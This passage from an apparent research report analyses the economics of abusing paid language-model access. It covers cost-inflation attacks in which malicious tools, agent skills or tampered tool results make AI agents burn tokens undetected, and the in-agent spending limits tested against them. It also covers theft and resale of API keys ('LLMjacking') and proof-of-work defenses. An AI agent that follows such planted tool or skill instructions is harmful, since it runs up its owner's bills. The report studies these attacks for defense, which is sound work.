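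The agents usually also finished the task. On one of the two task sets, Llama 3.3 answered correctly 96% of the time after the full attack, compared with 98% with benign tools. Software for detecting suspicious behavior flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks because they contained nothing offensive or off-topic.

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on OpenClaw, a real agent program that users can extend with "skills", packages of instructions written by other people. They installed a malicious skill and ran it with three commercial models. OpenClaw can write and run small programs, and the models used these to generate the useless text instead of writing it all out. Their output stayed between 567 and 5,333 tokens, far below the tens of thousands in the simulator. The models and settings also differed, but a capable agent can evidently avoid much of the extra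 output that such an attack is meant to cause.

The input still grew, because each step added to the conversation, and reached between 2.7 and 16.4 times that of a normal request without the skill. The largest increase was on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the cost of a request rose from 2 cents to 29 cents. The heaviest attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiplied the input by only 5.1, but it raised the cost from 19 cents to $1.01, and the agent didn't return the expected result. Dong and colleagues calculated these costs at list prices and call them upper bounds. About nine-tenths of the input in the heaviest Gemini run came from the cache, and providers charge less for cached input.

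The published factors measure such different things that nobody should rank the attacks by them.

| Study | How the attack arrives | Largest result | Baseline | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Short text input | About 4,096 output tokens | The cap on output length | Commercial and open models |
| Fu and colleagues | Altered image | 367 times the output | Output for the unaltered image | Full access to the model, output limits relaxed |
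| Zhou and colleagues | Malicious tool | 658 times the output | Same task with an honest tool | Simulated agent |
| Dong and colleagues | Malicious skill | 16.4 times the input | Normal request without the skill | Real agent program |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tampered tool results | 14,293 times the input | First call of the same session | Test agent using real model services |

For a deployer, the most useful baseline is the cost of a normal session, and the factor means little without that cost beside it.

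### Limits inside the agent

Deleting old tool results is the simplest remedy, but it can make an agent fail when a task depends on them. Zhang and colleagues compared deletion with keeping everything and with compression, in which the agent's software replaces each old result with a short summary of its facts, without calling a model. On tasks where the agent didn't need the original results, keeping everything cost 21 to 36% more than deleting or compressing. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents that deleted them succeeded 2 times out of 12 with each of two providers, while agents that compressed them succeeded 10 times with one provider and 11 with the other.

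Compression makes each call cheaper but doesn't stop an agent from making more calls. The researchers therefore added four limits, which the agent's software checks before it calls the model again. At the middle setting, they were:

- at most 20,000 input tokens in a call and 50,000 in a session
- an alarm that stops the session if the input jumps sharply from one call to the next
- at most 15 tool calls in a session, and at most five turns with tool calls in a row
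- a spending limit of 10 cents per session

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against strict, middle and relaxed versions of the limits, and every version stopped all of them. The growth alarm usually acted first. It also went off in 2 of 1,050 normal runs. When the researchers designed attacks to grow too slowly for the alarm, the other limits stopped them at a cost of no more than 10.5 cents. In live tests the limits blocked 23 of 25 attacks, and the provider refused the other two because the requests were too large.

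Some of this protection also interrupted honest users. The limit of five turns in a row interrupted all 60 of the legitimate tasks that needed eight to twelve steps. Applying that limit only when the stored conversation was growing suspiciously ended those interruptions, but the spending limit still stopped seven of the tasks. In another test, 13 of 24 tasks finished under a fixed limit of 10 cents, and nine others stopped after nine of their ten steps. When the agent could spend up to 16 cents after the software had verified its progress, 22 finished. The extra 6 cents may explain more of the improvement than the progress checks do, but the experiment can't separate the two.

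A spending limit has to be higher than the cost of the most expensive task the deployer wants to allow. The long programming task priced earlier at $2.64 on Fable would need a limit of about $3. If the same limit applied to a simple question that normally costs 2 cents, an attacker could still multiply its cost by 150. Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness when they capped tokens and tool calls. The attack used as much of the allowance as it could, and the agent usually still finished the task. Setting different limits for different kinds of task would reduce how much an attacker could add to the bill.

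A spending limit that counts only money already spent also can't stop the call that crosses it. One call with 200,000 input tokens costs $1.60 on Fable, so a 10-cent limit must be combined with a cap on the size of each call.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether developers use such limits by reading the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects that connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. Seventeen projects had a working safeguard of at least one of the four kinds. Only one limited cost, and none had all four.

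The audit shows that an agent's owner can't count on the tool to limit spending, but it doesn't show how many agents limit it themselves. Most of the audited projects are on the tool's side of the connection, and a reading of public code would miss any limits a company sets in its configuration. Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent's software should set the limits, because only that software knows the task, the budget and the whole conversation. The maintainers of an official MCP software kit took the same view when they closed the researchers' report, saying that deciding what goes back to the model is the application's job.

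### When an attacker billed per token would bother

In all these examples the victim pays for the extra tokens, but an attacker using their own metered account would have to pay for them. Someone who makes Fable write 4,096 useless tokens this way owes Anthropic 16 cents. If that price covers the cost of the computing, Anthropic loses no money on the request, and the attacker can harm it only by making the service worse for other customers.

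Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, start from the premise that when attackers pay per token, an attack is worthwhile only if the damage outweighs the cost. They tested an attack that provokes very long answers on a server with one graphics processor and modern serving software. Even when half to three-quarters of the requests were malicious, other users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for the first word of an answer, and the rest of the answer arrived about 7% more slowly. The software handles many requests side by side and starts a new one whenever any of them finishes, so a very long answer takes up one place without blocking the others. The attacker therefore pays for thousands of tokens and mostly delays their own requests.

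Li and colleagues had found far worse damage, with a server's output falling to as little as 1% of normal. The equipment probably explains part of the difference. One of their test servers used four older consumer graphics cards and a general-purpose software library, and another, more powerful one processed requests strictly in order of arrival. When they made the second server switch between requests after every 1,024 tokens, it withstood a single attacker, though honest users with long tasks had to wait longer. A small company that runs its own model on basic software is therefore more vulnerable to long answers than a large provider is.

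Preparing an attack costs too little to deter anyone. Wang and colleagues found that plain written instructions cost 100 to 500 times less than elaborate searches for harmful inputs and produced answers of similar length. They also designed an attack on the server's memory, which did delay other users. On one model, the average wait for the first word rose from 0.15 seconds to between 11 and 36 seconds, and a test run cost the attacker 42 to 75 cents in tokens. The attack stopped working when they spread the model over eight processors. Someone with a grudge might pay a few dollars to attack a small service, but attacking a larger one costs more, and the provider can close the attacker's account.

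Denial of wallet makes more sense for an attacker who doesn't pay by the token, such as a visitor to a free chatbot or a subscriber on a flat plan. An attacker who tampers with a tool doesn't even need an account with the model provider. In all these cases the attack condition depends on V, the value of the damage to the attacker. Denial of wallet is less rewarding than other crimes because it gives the attacker nothing to sell, whereas someone who steals an API key can sell access to the model.

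A few people could profit, though. A tool owner who charges per use would earn more if agents called the tool more often than necessary. Zhang and colleagues also mention LeechHijack, a study of a tool that gets a victim's agent to do unauthorized work. An attacker who could use that work would gain computing power as well as cause the victim a loss.

### Evidence outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents an attack on a real victim. Zhou and colleagues used a simulator, and Dong and colleagues attacked their own installation and paid the bills themselves. Li and colleagues sent a limited number of queries to commercial services but overloaded only servers they had permission to use. Zhang and colleagues say they do not estimate how common such attacks are or what would motivate them.

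There is better evidence that the weaknesses exist in software people use. Zhang and colleagues cite a study, AgentDoS, that found 36 vulnerabilities of this general kind in 16 of 20 open-source agents. They also cite Khan's 2026 catalog of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. An overrun can happen without an attacker, since a program that keeps retrying a failed step can produce the same bill.

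That similarity also makes real attacks hard to count. If an agent returns the right answer but costs 82 cents instead of 1.4 cents, its owner may never investigate, and an owner who does may reasonably blame a bug.

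## Stolen access: from cryptocurrency mining to language models

For years, thieves who took over computing that other people paid for mostly used it to mine cryptocurrency. Since about 2024, they have increasingly sold access to language models instead. They break into much the same cloud accounts for both, but selling model access can earn them a far larger share of what the victim loses.

### Mining at someone else's expense

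Many cryptocurrencies reward people with new coins for doing the calculations that keep the currency's records secure. This process, called mining, uses a lot of computing time. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) reports tests of the cost of mining Monero, a currency that is hard to trace, on machines rented from Amazon's cloud business. The median cost was about $11,000 per coin when a coin sold for about $200, so renting machines to mine Monero made no financial sense.

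Someone who runs the same program on another person's machines keeps the $200 and doesn't pay the $11,000. In the attack condition, c drops to zero and only the cost of breaking in remains. Mining on other people's computers without permission is called cryptojacking. Like spammers' use of hijacked computers, it suits attackers who work in bulk. Starting in late 2019, TeamTNT, a group that may have been one person in Germany, scanned the internet for badly protected servers and automatically installed mining software on them. Lang adds that mining attracts much less police attention than extortion does.

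Cryptocurrency mining on compromised cloud accounts was common enough that attackers competed for access. ADMIN Magazine's *Cryptominers Target Cloud Infrastructure* cites a September 2022 Google report that found mining in 65% of compromised cloud accounts. Trend Micro's *Navigating the Landscape of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Mining* describes rival gangs fighting over every hour of access to the same victims' machines.

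Sysdig (2022), the security company Lang worked for, traced more than $8,100 worth of coins to TeamTNT and estimated that mining them had cost the victims more than $430,000. The victims lost $53 for every $1 TeamTNT gained, an externality ratio of 53, which is about half of Rao and Reiley's estimate for spam. An attacker who had to pay the victims' costs would have stopped at once, but BetaNews' *Cryptojacking* describes the attacker as spending £53 to receive £1.

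The estimate comes from one company, Sysdig, which sells protection against such attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* points out that it is based on one campaign and ten wallets, and that TeamTNT may have had other wallets. Missing wallets would make the totals too low but would hardly affect the ratio of losses to gains. Sysdig calculated the loss by multiplying the roughly 40 coins it found by $11,000, the cost of mining one coin on a rented machine, rather than by adding up victims' bills. If TeamTNT had mined 80 coins, both the gain and the loss would double. The ratio is $11,000 divided by the price of a coin, so at a price of $400 it would have been about 27.

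The estimated loss may also be too high, because Sysdig's method treats every hour of mining as an extra hour on somebody's bill. That is right if the thief starts new machines on the victim's account. But in much of what Lang describes, the thief infected servers that were already running, and a server rented by the hour usually costs the same whether it is busy or idle. The mining slowed those servers down but did not necessarily increase their owners' bills.

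Browser mining began as a proposed alternative to advertising. Coinhive, a service launched in September 2017, gave website owners a short program that mined Monero on visitors' computers while the page was open. Its makers intended visitors to knowingly contribute processor time and electricity instead of seeing ads. Coinhive kept 30% of the proceeds and the site's owner got the rest. But the program worked just as well without visitors' consent, and criminals soon planted it on sites they had broken into and collected the owner's share. Coinhive closed in March 2019, after Monero had lost more than 85% of its value in a year.

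### From machines to keys

LLMjacking, the use or resale of someone else's paid access to language models without permission, became publicly known in May 2024. Sysdig has since called it "the new cryptomining". The thief needs only a working API key or a session token (the data that keeps a user logged in), not control of a machine.

Programmers leave some keys in code they publish on GitHub, where thieves search for them. Malware collects others from infected computers. Okta analyzed one such collection, which appeared on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026 and came from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. It contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for large technology and AI companies, but only dozens of valid API keys. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes malicious software packages that steal credentials from each programmer who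 installs them and then spread through that programmer's releases.

A key can become worth stealing without its owner doing anything. Google had long let website owners put certain keys in public web pages, to display a map, for example. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* explains that these keys could silently gain access to Gemini, Google's language model, and that Google responded by replacing the whole type of key during 2026. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* relays a Reddit user's report that a stolen key led to $82,314 in charges over two days in February 2026. The user said the account normally cost about $180 a month.

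The people who steal keys often don't sell the access themselves. In a campaign that the company Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar, three linked groups found, checked and sold access to exposed AI systems. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that the shop that sold the access offered models from more than 30 providers and accepted PayPal.

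Such a shop works as a gateway. It issues the customer a key and accepts requests in the usual format. For each request, the gateway picks a real key from its pool, forwards the request to the provider, returns the answer and deducts the usage from the customer's balance. If the provider blocks one key, the gateway can use another. Unit 42 found that many of these services, which Chinese sellers call transfer stations, run on a few free, publicly available programs. Many of their customers are ordinary developers looking for lower prices.

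Unit 42 also explains that sellers want stolen keys because buying tokens at full price and reselling them at a discount loses money. A low price doesn't prove that a particular service uses stolen keys, since sellers can also offer discounts by using free trial credits or shared subscriptions.

### A bill of nearly $1 million

The most detailed account of the trade so far is *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2 by Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, the company's incident-response business. Mandiant had handled cases in finance, retail, technology and transportation that year. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's central finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organizations before anyone cut off the access. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers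 of LLMjacking* had estimated in 2024 that attacks could cost over $100,000 a day, and Google's report documents charges of that size in actual incidents.

Several of the victims had never used the AI service they paid for. In *LLMjacking*, David (2026) recounts from Google's report that thieves with credentials for an ordinary cloud account enabled the models themselves and ran up charges within minutes or hours. A company that doesn't buy AI may therefore still need to limit what its account can spend on it.

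The thieves took some care to avoid discovery. One group tested stolen keys by requesting a single token of output, which cost almost nothing and went unnoticed by the victim's monitoring. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes another attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud while watching the billing page to see how much the charges had grown.

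Google calls the resellers "LLM Mixers". One of them, Jet Night, sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) puts the price of a legitimate plan at $100 to $250. It also reports that Google linked Jet Night to someone who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs.

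If those calls produced the entire bill, each cost about $2. That is possible, since $2 pays for 250,000 input tokens at Fable's rates, and an agent deep in a long task can send that many in one call. Calls cost much less in an earlier burst that MSSP Alert describes, where 80,000 calls in three hours cost $24,000 to $30,000, or 30 to 38 cents each. The bill probably built up over more than eight hours, because Sugue gives it and the eight-hour burst as separate facts, and a report of $1 million lost in eight hours would hardly have led with $100,000 in a day.

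The number of losses this large is also uncertain. Okta and Unit 42 each mention a victim with a bill of nearly $1 million too, so the three reports could describe three incidents or the same one. All three companies sell security services, and they learn mostly of cases bad enough for the victim to call for help. Okta also describes a smaller case, in which a software architect found $25,000 of unauthorized use on a bill in April.

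### What the thief gets for each dollar on the victim's bill

A miner sells coins at the world price, which takes no account of how expensive the machine was. A reseller of stolen queries competes with the provider's own price list, because a customer who didn't buy from the reseller might have to pay the full rate. The reseller can therefore charge some fraction of exactly what the victim loses. With a discount of d, the reseller takes in 1 − d for each dollar billed to the victim, and the externality ratio is

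ratio = 1/(1 − d)

Hackread reports discounts of 40 to 60% off official prices at the shop in Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Tom's Hardware reports 90% in *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*, and SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* reports up to 90%. The table applies these discounts to a victim's bill of $100,000, assuming that everything sold came from stolen keys. The results are revenue before the thieves' expenses, as is Sysdig's figure for mining.

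| What the thieves do with the access | Their revenue | Externality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Monero, at Sysdig's 2022 ratio | $1,900 | 53 |
| Resell queries at 90% off | $10,000 | 10 |
| Resell queries at 60% off | $40,000 | 2.5 |
| Resell queries at 40% off | $60,000 | 1.7 |

Even at the largest of these discounts, the ratio for resale is about a fifth of the ratio for mining. Splitting the work between thieves and resellers doesn't change this, because the money a reseller pays a thief for a key stays within the trade.

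The true ratio may be lower still, because SOCRadar reports that gateways secretly swap in a cheaper model for nearly half of calls. Suppose a customer pays $10 for what should be $100 worth of queries to Fable, and the gateway sends half of them to a model that costs almost nothing. The victim then loses about $50, and the ratio falls from 10 to 5. The customer's real discount is about 80%, and many of the answers are worse.

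But the discounts are only rough evidence about theft. SOCRadar traces the supply to fraudulent and pooled accounts rather than to stolen keys. If the gateway uses free credits, the provider bears the loss, and its cost of answering is below its list price. Okta's figure of 70 to 90% off is also hard to use because it refers to subscriptions. Someone who hijacks a $200 flat-price plan adds nothing to the subscriber's bill, however many queries they send within its limits.

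On an unlimited plan, by contrast, Jet Night earns $60 a month from each customer however many queries the customer sends, while the victims' bills rise with every query. The ratio of the victims' losses to Jet Night's revenue is the average customer's monthly usage divided by $60, and it would exceed mining's 53 if that usage were worth more than $3,180. Jet Night's customer count is not public. If the service had 900 customers, about as many as Okta counted at Poison Claude, the service that ran on free credits, it would take in $54,000 a month. The ratio would then be about 19 for a month in which the victims lost $1 million.

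An older case supports the same conclusion. Information Security Buzz, reporting on research by Sysdig, describes a gateway that sold access for $30 a month. It also describes a snapshot of a gateway, perhaps a different one, that had used nearly $50,000 worth of tokens in four and a half days. At that rate, a month's use would cost about $333,000. A seller charging $30 a month would need 210 subscribers to bring the ratio of token cost to subscription revenue down to 53, and more than 11,000 to bring it down to 1.

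The $50,000 estimate is probably too high, though. Most of it is $38,951.55 for 865.59 million Claude 3 Opus tokens, or exactly $45 per million. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for that model, so the $45 average is correct only if half the tokens were output. Input usually makes up far more than half of a conversation's tokens. If nine-tenths were input, the same number of tokens would have cost about $18,000.

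So resale by the token clearly has a lower ratio than mining, and resale at a flat price probably does too. One reason is that mining wastes more. A miner uses $11,000 of computing to produce something worth $200, and nobody gets the other $10,800, whereas a stolen query gives the customer an answer. If the customer would otherwise have paid full price, the reseller and the customer together gain as much as the victim loses. Unlimited plans bring back some of the waste, because customers will run tasks they would never have paid for.

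### Whether resale beats mining

Thieves care about the revenue column rather than the ratio because they usually have limited time before the owner notices, and the account can run up only so large a bill in that time. If the owner cuts off access after $100,000 in charges, mining brings in $1,900 and resale at 90% off brings in $10,000. Resale at 40% off brings in more than thirty times as much as mining.

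Resale may also be harder to detect through technical monitoring. Mining keeps processors unusually busy, which monitoring software can easily detect. A stolen query looks like any other query, and even a busy account isn't obviously suspicious, since a single legitimate user may make 500 to 1,000 calls a day, according to MSSP Alert. The theft shows up sooner on the bill, if somebody checks it, but a gateway with a large pool of keys can spread its customers' requests across them so that no single bill jumps.

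Mining has a great advantage over reselling model access, because a miner can sell any amount of coin at the market price without having to find customers. A reseller has to advertise, take payments, replace keys that stop working and keep customers who can leave for another gateway. Investigators can also find the storefront. The table leaves out the cost of all this.

There seem to be plenty of customers. gogoduck912, a personal blog about the Chinese gateways, guesses that the market may be worth ten times as much as OpenRouter, a large legitimate service of a similar kind, which it puts at $50 million a year. The guess covers all gateways, however they get their access, and the blog argues that their finances never quite worked. Some of the demand has little to do with price. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their models in China, so a developer there can't simply pay the official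 rate. Tom's Hardware reports that after Anthropic blocked Chinese-controlled companies and tightened its identity checks, each new control created a new market for ways around it.

Google expects criminals to prioritize LLMjacking over cryptojacking, according to Muncaster. The revenue figures make that forecast reasonable, at least for thieves who have found a reseller to supply. Thieves can still mine on a stolen server that has no model access. A 2022 finding put miners in 65% of compromised cloud accounts, but there is no comparable figure yet for LLMjacking, so the extent of the shift is unknown.

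### When a higher price helps the thief

Metering doesn't deter someone with a stolen key, whose c is zero whatever the provider charges. The provider's price instead turns up on the other side of the attack condition, in V, because it determines what the query will fetch. If P is the official price of a query, F is now the cost of obtaining the key, and m is the number of queries the thief can sell before it stops working, theft pays when

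(1 − d) × P > F/m

Suppose a key lasts long enough to generate 100 million output tokens. On Fable these would cost $4,000 at the official rate, and a reseller offering 90% off would get $400 for them. On Luna they would cost $50 and bring in $5. Someone who needs an hour to find a working key will probably bother for Fable but not for Luna. If Anthropic doubled Fable's price and the demand for cheap access held up, the same key would bring the reseller $800.

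Sysdig, Okta and Unit 42 all say that expensive models drive the theft. None of them has measured how theft changes when prices change, and the evidence on which models thieves choose is mixed. In the snapshot with the $50,000 bill, Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most expensive models available, accounted for less than half of the tokens but nearly four-fifths of the estimated cost. Customers may have wanted it because it was also among the best models. Sysdig found DeepSeek-V3, a very cheap model, on a gateway of this kind within days of the model's release in December 2024. A gateway that already has customers and a way to get keys can add another model with little extra work.

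A hard spending cap limits how much a reseller can earn from a stolen key, even if the provider doubles its rates. If the cap is $500 and the reseller sells access at 90% off, the most it can earn is $50. This works only while the thief can't change the cap, and Unit 42 warns that someone with a privileged developer account can remove billing limits and turn off the alerts.

Resale also lowers the price for abusers who have not stolen access themselves. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat researchers, warned of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" run on other people's tokens. A fraudster who earned an average of half a cent from each message that Fable writes would lose money at the official price of 2.8 cents a message, but would make a profit at 90% off, when a message costs 0.28 cents. To make the fraud unprofitable by price alone, Anthropic would have to charge more than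 5 cents a message, an increase of about 80%. Its honest customers would pay the full increase, and a reseller who sold as many queries at the same discount would earn about 80% more from every stolen key.

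## Charging the sender: what email spam showed

A charge high enough to stop abusers also falls on everyone else. Engineers faced this problem with junk email long before anyone sold access to language models. Sending one more email costs almost nothing, so in 1992 two computer scientists proposed that senders should have to spend computing time instead of money. Few email systems adopted the idea, but since 2025 many website owners have used it against programs that collect text for AI companies.

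Spam seemed easy to deter with a small charge on senders. Rao and Reiley estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. In an earlier version of their paper, they put spam's ratio of loss to gain at three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of pollution from cars.

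Spammers earned very little from each message. Laurie and Clayton's *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) uses an estimate of 47 billion spam emails a day. At that volume, revenue of $200 million a year comes to about a thousandth of a cent per email, though this is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different years. A charge of that size would have wiped out the spammers' revenue, and someone who sent 60 emails a day would have paid about 22 cents a year. But nobody had a cheap way to collect such a small charge from every sender in the world. Laurie and Clayton remark that almost no one wanted to use real money, apart from people who hoped for a handling fee.

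### Paying with computing time

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that the sender's computer perform a moderately hard calculation for every email. Adam Back independently invented the best-known version, Hashcash, in 1997. Both are forms of proof of work, in which the sender must solve a puzzle before the recipient accepts the message. The puzzle takes much more computation to solve than to check.

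Hashcash relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a long, random-looking number called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one character changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a better way than trial and error to find a text whose hash has a particular form.

The sender's program joins the recipient's address, the date and a counter into one line of text and calculates its hash. If the hash begins with, say, 20 binary zeros, the program attaches the line to the email as a stamp. If not, it adds one to the counter and tries again. Each attempt has a 1 in 2^20 chance of success, so the program needs about a million attempts on average. This took an ordinary computer of the time about a second. The recipient's computer checks the stamp by calculating a single hash.

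The stamp contains the recipient's address, so a spammer can't use it for anyone else. The recipient's computer also rejects any stamp it has seen before. An ordinary sender would hardly notice the extra second, but a spammer with a million addresses would need nearly 12 days on one machine.

Computers differ greatly in speed, though. According to Laurie and Clayton, a puzzle that took 10 seconds on a fast desktop could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a handheld organizer. Memory speeds vary much less than processor speeds, so researchers designed puzzles that depend on reading from memory. With the best puzzles, the slowest machines took only about four times as long as the fastest.

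### How hard the puzzle would have to be

Laurie and Clayton calculated how long the puzzle would have to take to stop spam, then checked whether honest senders could spend that long on each email. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which they had to exempt because the operator of a large list couldn't solve a puzzle for every subscriber.

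They began with a spammer who buys computers. A suitable machine cost $500 and lasted about 1,000 days, or 50 cents a day. Electricity added 25 cents a day, and the internet connection at most another 25. A spammer who also wanted $1 of profit would need to earn $2 a day from each machine. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, that meant sending 40,000 emails a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that took 2.2 seconds to solve for each email would keep a machine from sending that many.

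Honest senders could easily have tolerated a 2.2-second puzzle. But if puzzles drove many spammers out of business, the rest could raise their prices, and spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email. Whether advertisers could afford that again depended on the response rate. Laurie and Clayton took a rate of 0.003%, or one sale per 33,000 emails, from a few examples in newspapers. At 0.1 cents per email, each sale would cost an advertiser $33 in emails. Some sellers made more than that on a sale, since a mortgage lead was worth $50, and fake medicines that cost $2.50 to make sold for $59.95. At that price per email, a machine could earn its $2 from only 2,000 emails a day, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

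A limit of 2,000 emails is 33 times the 60 that an average honest sender sends. But spammers would buy the machines that solved puzzles fastest, while honest senders would use whatever they had. Fast machines are four times as fast as slow ones, which reduces the margin to a factor of about 8.

Many spammers sent email through other people's computers, which were badly protected or infected with viruses, instead of buying their own. One virus, MyDoom, had infected between half a million and a million machines in January 2004. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million machines and set a target of one spam email for every 100 legitimate ones. To meet that target, the machines could send no more than 250 million emails a day, or 250 each, so each email would need a puzzle that took 346 seconds to compute. The limit per machine fell to about four times what the average honest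 user sent. Someone who sent the average 60 emails a day would need nearly six hours of computing.

A margin of 4 or 8 is too small because people's use of email varies so much. Laurie and Clayton looked at one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Although 93.5% sent fewer than 60 emails, 1.56% sent more than four times that number and 0.62% sent more than eight times. The hourly figures were worse, because many people switched on their computers only shortly before sending their email. The 43-second puzzle, which allows 83 emails an hour, would have obstructed 5% of the senders, and the 346-second puzzle, which allows about 11, would have obstructed 13%.

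"Obstructed" may be too strong a word for some of those people, since an email that leaves an hour late usually does no harm. The delay would matter more to a business that confirms orders by email. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a scheme requiring the same work for every email wasn't viable.

### What spam actually earned

The assumed response rate was far too high. Kanich and colleagues measured the actual rate directly in *Spamalytics* (2008). They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and changed the links in some of its spam to lead to a copy of an online pharmacy, which recorded attempts to buy but took no money. In 26 days Storm sent almost 350 million of these emails, which led to about 10,500 visits and 28 attempts to buy.

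That is one sale for every 12 million emails, a rate about 370 times lower than Laurie and Clayton had assumed. (Their 0.003% matches the share of emails that led to a visit.) The 28 orders came to $2,732, or 0.0008 cents per email, which is close to the thousandth of a cent implied by Rao and Reiley's total. At this sales rate, an advertiser paying 0.1 cents per email would need to bring in more than $12,000 per sale. Advertisers using this kind of spam therefore could not have paid the higher price that would have made a 43-second puzzle necessary.

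The table repeats Laurie and Clayton's calculations and adds one that uses Storm's revenue. For bought machines, the margin allows for spammers' faster equipment.

| Spammer's machines | Revenue per email | Emails per machine per day | Puzzle needed | Margin over average honest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought, 2004 market price | 0.005 cents | 40,000 | 2.2 seconds | 167 |
| Bought, price rises to its old peak | 0.1 cents | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 8 |
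| Bought, Storm's measured revenue | 0.0008 cents | 250,000 | 0.35 seconds | about 1,000 |
| A million hijacked, spam cut to 1% | Not used | 250 | 346 seconds | 4 |

A puzzle that took about a third of a second to solve would have been enough against a pharmacy spammer who bought computers, and hardly any honest sender would have noticed it. Kanich and colleagues studied only one network, and mail servers refused about three-quarters of its messages, so the sales rate among people who saw the emails was higher than the rate per message sent. But even ten times Storm's revenue would leave a margin of about 100.

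The calculation for hijacked machines still holds, because the number of emails a million stolen computers could send doesn't depend on the price of an email or the response rate. It does assume that spammers would keep sending them. At Storm's rate, the operator of a million machines would earn about $2,000 a day with a 346-second puzzle, compared with about $380,000 without one, and might well find a better use for the machines. But an email that tricks someone into revealing a bank password could still be worth sending, and the machines' owners would pay for the electricity used to solve the puzzle.

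### Charging suspicious senders more

Laurie and Clayton's scheme required the same work from every sender. Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, replied that the work could depend on the sender's record. In their scheme, a sender in good standing solves a 10-second puzzle for each email. When a filter identifies one of the sender's emails as spam, the next 14 require 350 seconds each. New senders also start at 350 seconds per email, because more than 95% of email from previously unseen addresses was malicious. A newcomer's first 14 emails would take 82 minutes of computing.

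Liu and Camp simulated this with a filter that classified 99% of spam and 1% of honest emails as spam. Spammers needed 349 seconds per email on average, and honest senders needed 52.

Honest senders needed far more than 10 seconds per email because the filter mistook one honest email in 100 for spam, and the sender's next 14 emails then took 350 seconds each. About 13% of an honest sender's emails therefore took the longer time, which brings the average to about 54 seconds (13% of 350 plus 87% of 10), close to the simulated figure. Even with no basic puzzle and a shorter penalty of ten emails, the average honest email took 32 seconds.

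The 52-second average is also longer than the 43-second puzzle that Laurie and Clayton had judged unworkable. Liu and Camp, who used an earlier version of that paper with somewhat different numbers, took about 50 seconds as acceptable. They got better results in later tests with the ten-email penalty and the 10-second basic puzzle, where honest senders needed about 42 seconds and spammers still needed 349.

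A mail service with a filter this good could delete the spam instead of setting puzzles. At 2004 volumes, a filter that caught 99% would let through about 470 million spam emails a day, or 2% of the number of legitimate ones. That is already close to Laurie and Clayton's target of 1%. The scheme helps more when the filter is poor. In another of Liu and Camp's tests, the filter caught only 60% of spam, so deletion alone would have let 40% through. With the puzzles, spammers still needed 348 seconds per email, out of a possible 370, because each detected email led to harder puzzles for the next ten.

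The scheme does shift some of the burden to victims. If someone's hijacked computer sends spam, the owner's own emails will take almost six minutes each until the computer's record is clean again.

Liu and Camp also assumed that everyone would use the system. In a 2007 version of the paper, *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, Liu concluded only that proof of work "could work" and suggested that too few people had adopted it. In Microsoft's Penny Black project, a central server issued a ticket for each email. Liu pointed out that the server might show Microsoft who was writing to whom, which its competitors would be unlikely to accept. SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, treated a valid Hashcash stamp as a sign that an email was genuine, but its developers removed the feature in 2019.

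### Cutting off the payments

Spammers who sell goods also need a way to get paid. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought products advertised in spam and traced the payments. Three banks handled payment for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

A spammer can replace a blocked computer in moments, but a merchant whose bank closes its account has to persuade another bank to open one. Pressure on the banks lowers the value of a successful attack, V in the attack condition, and puts no burden on honest senders of email. It does little against someone who uses spam to steal passwords, because they have no customers to charge. The shop in Operation Bizarre Bazaar sold stolen model access and accepted PayPal, so it was exposed in the same way as the pharmacies.

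### Puzzles for model queries

Dziedzic and colleagues applied variable puzzles to machine learning in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022). In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. Under their proposal, users must solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before they receive an answer. The server uses a method from privacy research to estimate how much information a user's queries have extracted from the model, and sets harder puzzles as the estimate rises. In tests on image classifiers, attackers had to do up to 100 times as much computing, while the work for ordinary users at most doubled.

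An attacker can weaken this defense by spreading queries over many accounts, so that no single account seems to extract much. The three companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude averaged only about 670 exchanges per account.

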